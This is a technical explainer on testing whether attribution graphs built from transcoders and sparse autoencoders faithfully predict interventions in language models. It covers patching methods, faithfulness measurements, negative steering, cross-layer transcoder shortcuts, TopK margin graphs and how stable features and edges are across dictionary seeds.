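An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, in which error vectors and attention patterns stay fixed. To test whether an edge holds in the original model, researchers must change a feature in that model and compare the result with the graph's prediction. In the case studies, they did this for selected groups of features and mostly checked the direction of the effect. Predicting the size of the effect for any feature at any later layer is harder.

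### Two ways to change a cross-layer feature

The original model has no transcoder features, so changing one means changing the MLP outputs by the vectors its decoder would write. Subtracting the decoder vectors of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) feature at each layer during a forward pass may remove some of the feature's effect twice.

Suppose a feature writes 2 units along some direction at layer 2 and 1 unit at layer 3, for a total of 3. Suppose also that the original MLP at layer 3 writes its unit because it reads the 2 units from layer 2. Subtracting the 2 units at layer 2 then already makes the layer-3 MLP write 1 unit less. If the researcher also subtracts the decoder's 1 unit at layer 3, the total falls by 4 instead of 3.

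Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching:

1. Record the output of every MLP during an ordinary forward pass.
2. Choose a range of layers. For each one, add the change in the feature's activation, multiplied by its decoder vector for that layer, to the recorded output.
3. Hold the MLPs in the range at these new values and let the later layers respond.

With a range that includes layers 2 and 3, the total in the example falls by exactly 3.

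The drawback is that MLPs inside the range can't respond to the change. In the acronym example, the "Analytics" features act on the output "DAG" mostly through features in layer 13 and later. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expect the effect of suppressing them to level off as the range approaches layer 13 and to shrink if the range extends further. A range that covered the whole model would fix every MLP output, so the experiment would no longer test how the model responds. Ameisen and colleagues usually try several ranges and report the one with the largest effect, which biases the results in the graph's favour.

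Iterative patching lets features inside the range respond to the change. The researcher changes one feature, recalculates the features that read from the altered residual stream, decodes them, and repeats this layer by layer. At the end of the range, the resulting stream goes back into the original model. This method includes knock-on effects, but inside the range they are calculated by the transcoder, so they reflect the replacement model. Errors can also compound through repeated encoding and decoding. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for testing edges because it makes a more precise change.

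### Why a direct edge almost always passes

Suppose a graph has a path from feature A to feature B, then to feature C and an output token. A researcher multiplies A's activation by $M$ and ends the patching range where B reads the stream. With attention patterns frozen, and leaving aside changes in normalization, B's preactivation changes by

$$(M - 1)\,A_{A \to B}$$

where $A_{A \to B}$ is the edge from A to B. This has to happen, because the experiment sends A's decoder vectors to B's encoder vector through the same linear maps that defined the edge. Ameisen and colleagues say that the effect on B comes "for free".

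The effect on C tests whether the original MLP responds as B does. B's activation can't show this, because it only measures the residual stream along B's encoder vector. Suppose B falls from 3 to 0 and each unit of B adds 1 to C. Leaving aside any direct effect of A, the graph predicts that C falls by 3. But if the MLP was responding mostly to something that usually accompanies B, its output might change by only a third as much, and C would fall by 1. The edge from A to B correctly predicts the change in B in both cases.

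In the Dallas experiment, for example, the "Texas" features were almost certain to weaken, so the switch to other states' capitals was much better evidence.

### How closely the two models agree

In one of several tests, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph on 20 prompts and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Influence, which sums over all paths, predicted these changes best, followed by direct edges to the output and then the feature's activation.

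They then compared the influence of one feature on another with the relative change in the second feature's activation when they ablated the first. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, averaged 0.72 over 20 prompts. A correlation of 1 would mean that pairs with more influence always showed larger effects.

This is good evidence that influence helps find the features that matter. But the measure doesn't account for whether an effect is positive or negative, and a ranking can be correct even if every predicted size is wrong. The pairs also include direct edges, which nearly always pass the test. A separate correlation for pairs connected only through other features would be stricter.

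The most demanding comparison applies the same change to the local replacement model and the original model, then compares how their internal states respond. Ameisen and colleagues call the extent of this agreement mechanistic faithfulness. They froze attention in both models and made three kinds of change at single token positions:

- adding a feature's encoder vector to the stream
- adding a random direction
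- changing a feature at an earlier layer

The researchers measured how each disturbance changed the states of the language model and the replacement model at each later layer, then compared the changes. Of the three kinds of disturbance, they consider changes to earlier features the most realistic. Random directions may have little effect in the model, and encoder vectors are the directions to which the replacement model is most sensitive.

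One layer after the change, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalized squared error was about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a squared error of $2(1 - 0.8) = 0.4$ relative to their squared length, so after one layer the replacement model probably gets the size of the response roughly right, with most of the error in its direction.

The discrepancies grow considerably over further layers. The predicted direction of the change gets worse gradually, but its predicted size can become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the local replacement model's fixed normalization denominators cause this. In the original model, a larger residual stream leads to a larger denominator, which limits how much a disturbance can grow. Fixing the denominators removes that limit.

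Larger dictionaries didn't improve predictions of how interventions change activations. The largest ones were slightly less accurate about the direction of the change and less accurate about its size, even though they reconstruct ordinary activations better. Lower reconstruction error therefore doesn't guarantee better predictions about interventions.

For this reason, long paths are the least certain part of a graph. Many interventions on long paths still had the expected effect on the output, but those experiments changed whole groups of features, at whichever layers gave the largest effect, and mostly tested whether the effect was in the right direction.

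### Why zero is often not enough

Removing a feature often leaves the model's output almost unchanged, so Ameisen and colleagues set the feature to a negative multiple of its original activation. They describe their choice of steering strengths as ad hoc and suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

Suppose a later feature receives 10 units of a signal, 4 of them from a group of earlier features a researcher has identified. The other 6 might come from an error node or from similar features outside the group. Setting the group to zero leaves 6 units. Multiplying the group's activations by −1 leaves $6 - 4 = 2$, and multiplying them by −1.5 leaves none.

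In the acronym example, the group that promotes an "A" as the next letter has only one feature, while the group for "D" has six. Multiplying the "A" feature by −1 hardly affected the output, but multiplying it by −5 did. Some of this difference is expected, since the "A" feature acts through other features.

Negative steering can show whether a group of features can influence an output, but it is weaker evidence about how much the group normally contributes. If the model responded linearly, multiplying a feature's activation by −5 would have six times the effect of setting it to zero. Negative steering also puts the model in a state it never reaches on real text, because feature activations are never negative. A researcher who needs strong steering should therefore also report the effect of setting the features to zero.

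### When one feature replaces two steps

A CLT can match the model's activations and still leave out one of the model's steps. The training penalty may even encourage this, because it increases with every active feature but rises very little when a feature that is already active writes to another layer.

The penalty from the section on transcoders adds $\tanh(c\,\lVert W \rVert\, a)$ for each active feature, where $a$ is the feature's activation and $\lVert W \rVert$ is the length of all its decoder vectors joined together. Suppose two features at different layers each have $c\,\lVert W \rVert\, a = 2$. Together they add $2 \tanh(2) \approx 1.93$. If the earlier feature instead produces the later one's output as well as its own, its combined decoder becomes $\sqrt{2}$ times as long, and the total is $\tanh(2\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.99$. The penalty falls by nearly half even if the model really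 takes two steps.

Researchers demonstrated this with a small network whose weights they had set by hand. It takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. Its first layer has four neurons:

$$\text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad \text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad \text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

Each neuron in the first layer outputs 1 for one of the ways a pair can differ. A single neuron in the second layer adds these outputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it outputs 1 only if both pairs differ.

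A first-layer feature can skip the second step by computing $a - b + c - d$. This sum is 4 for the input (1, −1, 1, −1) and at most 2 for every other input, so a threshold of 3 makes the feature active only on that input. Four such features cover every case where both pairs differ. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the trained CLT used this kind of lookup table and had no active features in the second layer, but it still reconstructed both layers perfectly on all 16 inputs.

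When both pairs differ, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) needs only one active feature, but a faithful description needs three, two in the first layer and one in the second. A set of per-layer transcoders learned the second step because its first-layer features can't write to the second layer. Cutting the connection between the network's two layers makes the original network always output 0, but the CLT wrongly predicts that nothing changes.

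There are signs of the same bias in language models. In GPT-2 Small, a CLT often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later layers, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in all layers. In graphs for Gemma-2-2B, CLT features in the first two layers made nearly all the positive contributions. With per-layer transcoders, contributions accumulated steadily across layers.

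These patterns are weak evidence that steps are missing, because they would also appear if CLTs merged only redundant copies, as their designers intended. A graph also counts everything a CLT feature writes as coming from the layer where it reads, which shifts contributions towards the early layers.

A more direct example comes from the MIT License, a standard software licence in which "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". Per-layer transcoders had features in late layers of Gemma-2-2B that are active on lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". It had a similar effect on a made-up licence, so the features aren't specific to the memorized text. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graph had no equivalent features. Someone who saw only that graph would probably conclude that the model had just memorized the phrase,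 while the per-layer graph suggests that it also uses general grammar.

This CLT may simply have missed a feature, as any dictionary can. The researchers argue that the penalty makes such gaps systematic, but one prompt isn't enough to establish that. The two dictionaries also came from different training projects, so their architecture may not be the only reason for the difference.

Another objection is that a shortcut matters only if it gives wrong predictions on new inputs. A shortcut can do so in the toy network. With $a = 1.5$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, the original network outputs 0.5, but the sum that each shortcut feature reads is at most 2.5, so no shortcut feature is active. The researchers also hold that two circuits could agree on every input and still work differently. For causal edges, the circuits must agree under interventions on the intermediate steps, and the toy CLT fails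 this test.

Ameisen and colleagues raise the same concern about the Copenhagen chain, but their measurements don't show a general advantage for per-layer transcoders. The two types had similar cosine similarities to the original model after a disturbance. Per-layer transcoders had a lower squared error after one layer, but errors then accumulated slightly faster in the largest ones.

One proposed remedy is to penalize each layer's decoder vector separately, so that writing to more layers incurs a larger penalty. In an informal trial with CLTs for Qwen-3, this made little difference to how the active features were spread over the layers. Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would limit shortcuts to those layers.

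### When a change alters which features are active

With TopK dictionaries, even a small change to one feature can switch others on or off. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) tested how often this happens between residual-stream SAEs at adjacent layers. The usual prediction takes the derivative of each later preactivation with respect to the earlier feature and assumes that the same features stay active.

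Suppose a TopK dictionary keeps the top two features, and the three highest preactivations are 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. An ablation lowers the second to 2.8. The third feature is now in the top two, so its activation rises from 0 to 2.9, and the second feature's activation falls from 3.0 to 0. In the usual prediction, the second feature's activation falls only to 2.8 and the third's stays at 0, which misses almost all of the change even though every predicted preactivation is correct.

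Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted changes to all the preactivations and then reapplies the TopK rule. A feature's margin is how far its preactivation would have to move, with the others fixed, to switch the feature on or off. The margin graph is exact if the model's response is linear along the intervention.

In five public pairs of TopK dictionaries for small Pythia models, ablating one feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74–89% of cases. The table compares three pairs for layers 3 and 4. A perfect prediction has an error of 0, and always predicting no change gives an error of 1.

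| Dictionaries | Ablations that switched a feature on or off | Share of the squared change from those features | Median error, same features active | Median error, margin graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, TopK | 84% | 77% | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, TopK | 88% | 80% | 0.794 | 0.128 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, ReLU | 69% | 5% | 0.075 | 0.022 |

Features switched on or off under the ReLU rule too, but this mattered much less. A ReLU activation reaches or leaves zero gradually, whereas a TopK activation jumps. The last two rows use the same model and layers, but their dictionaries also differ in how they were trained.

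JumpReLU probably falls between TopK and ReLU. A feature's activation still jumps when it crosses the threshold, but the feature doesn't have to rank above others to be active. Li defines margins for JumpReLU but tests only TopK and ReLU, so the results don't show how serious the problem is for the JumpReLU dictionaries that Ameisen and colleagues use.

Small changes are easier to predict. When Li reduced a feature by 10% instead of removing it, the set of active features changed in only 19–25% of cases. For the first pair in the table, the median error was 0.017 for the usual prediction and 0.010 for the margin graph.

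The effect of removing many features is harder to predict. When Li removed all 16 active features at a position on the same pair, the margin graph had an error of 0.670, slightly worse than the usual prediction's 0.631. Integrated gradients followed by a new TopK selection reduced the error to 0.124. This matters for experiments on supernodes, which change many features at once.

If a researcher needs only the new activations, running the model again is often easier. For 48 interventions at one position, exact recomputation took 2.9 milliseconds on an A100 GPU, while the margin graph took 10.3.

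### Why better feature predictions gave worse output predictions

Li then tested whether the margin graph's more accurate activations also predict the model's output. The task was subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, with prompts that stop just before the verb. After each intervention at layer 3, Li put the predicted activations into the model at layer 4, kept the SAE's old reconstruction error, and ran the remaining layers as usual. The table gives the mean error, over 4,893 interventions, in the predicted change in the logit difference between the correct and incorrect verb forms.

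| Activations used at layer 4 | Mean error in logits |
|---|---|
| Predicted, same features active | 0.146 |
| Unchanged | 0.237 |
| Exact | 0.269 |
| Predicted by the margin graph | 0.285 |

Even the exact activations did worse than leaving everything unchanged. The margin graph's remaining mistakes therefore can't be the main problem.

The problem is the old reconstruction error. An SAE splits the residual stream into decoded features and an error, so a change in the stream splits in the same way:

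$$\Delta x = \sum_i \Delta a_i\, d_i + \Delta\varepsilon$$

In the three-feature example, one activation falls by 3.0 and another rises by 2.9. If the two features' decoder vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular, the sum of the decoded features changes by a vector of length $\sqrt{3.0^2 + 2.9^2} \approx 4.2$. The stream may have moved by only 0.3, so the reconstruction error must change by almost 4.2 in the opposite direction to cancel the excess. If a researcher updates the features but keeps the old error, the stream moves about 14 times as far as it should.

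The effect was smaller in the real dictionaries, but still large enough to matter. The features that switched on or off typically produced a decoded change 1.25 to 1.72 times as long as the actual change in the stream. Because the usual prediction leaves out these jumps, it is wrong about which features are active, but it happens to avoid much of the excess and so comes closer to the actual output.

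The same omission makes predictions across two blocks inaccurate. Li predicted activations at layer 5 of Pythia-70M after changing a feature at layer 3. When Li decoded the predicted features at layer 4 and passed only that change to the next block, the median error was 0.884 with the usual prediction and 0.999 with the margin graph. Even using the exact features at layer 4 gave an error of 0.996, no better than predicting no change. When Li kept the change in the residual stream through both blocks and applied the dictionary only at the end, the error fell to 0.053.

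A path through SAE features at successive layers can miss most of an effect, even when each activation along it is correct. The path must also include the error nodes, and their values must respond to the intervention. This fits what Marks and colleagues found: circuits stopped working without the residual stream's error nodes.

This problem should be smaller in transcoder graphs, because a feature's output stays in the residual stream and only the MLPs' responses pass through the dictionary. But the local replacement model also holds its error vectors fixed, so the graph omits any change an intervention causes in what the transcoder fails to reconstruct. This probably contributes to the discrepancies that build up over several layers. Li's output test covers one task and one pair of SAEs, so the size of the problem in other models is unknown.

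### Whether another dictionary gives the same edges

Even accurate predictions could depend on the particular dictionary. A number called the seed sets the random weights that training starts from, and a different seed leads to a different set of features.

Graphs can look stable when they share a dictionary. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* compares graphs that trace the same concept at adjacent layers on the same prompt. Starting at roughly layers 8 to 12, about 90% of the features that appear in either graph appear in both. Some of this overlap is expected because both graphs draw on the same earlier layers. The overlap also doesn't show that a new dictionary would produce the same features.

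*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tests whether the same features appear when pairs of transcoders are trained on one layer of Gemma 3 4B with different seeds. A feature counts as shared if the other transcoder has one with similar encoder and decoder vectors (cosine similarities above 0.7). In most of the setups, over half of the shared features were "neuron features", which essentially reproduce a neuron of the original MLP. Widening the transcoders added few shared features. These results strengthen the case for tracing circuits with the model's neurons, which don't depend on a transcoder's seed.

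Edges are less likely to recur than features because the features at both ends have to recur. If a fifth of the features at each of two layers recur independently, both ends recur for only one in 25 of the edges between those layers.

Looking for exact counterparts may be too strict, however, since one dictionary can divide a concept among several features. Li therefore wrote each feature of one SAE as a combination of up to 32 features of another. Let $D$ hold the decoder vectors of the earlier layer, $E$ the encoder vectors of the later layer and $J$ the model's derivative between them. The edge weights are $W = EJD$. Suppose dictionary A's decoder vectors are combinations of B's, so that $D_A = D_B M$, where the matrix $M$ holds the coefficients. Suppose the same is true of its encoder vectors, with coefficients $N$, so that $E_A = N E_B$. Substituting both into the formula for A's edge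 weights gives

$$W_A = N\,W_B\,M$$

One dictionary's edges can then be calculated from the other's without matching individual features.

Li tried this with six SAE pairs for Pythia-70M that differed only in their seeds and the order of their training data. A score of 1 means that dictionary B's edges reproduce A's perfectly:

| Edges of A to reproduce | Features of B used | Score |
|---|---|---|
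| All | One counterpart for each feature | 0.22 |
| All | Combinations | 0.57 |
| Between active features | Combinations of all features | 0.85 |
| Between active features | Combinations of active features only | 0.47 |

Much of the structure therefore carries over, but not as the same features and edges. The drop from 0.85 to 0.47 matters most in practice, because attribution graphs normally contain only active features. Even two SAEs with the same starting weights, trained on the same data in a different order, scored 0.51 on this last comparison.

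Most of the missing part lies just below the TopK cutoff. Adding the 10% of B's inactive features closest to becoming active recovered 73% of the drop, while adding a random 10% recovered 11%. If an edge disappears when a researcher retrains the dictionary, the model's connection may be unchanged. One of the features that would represent it may now fall just below the cutoff.
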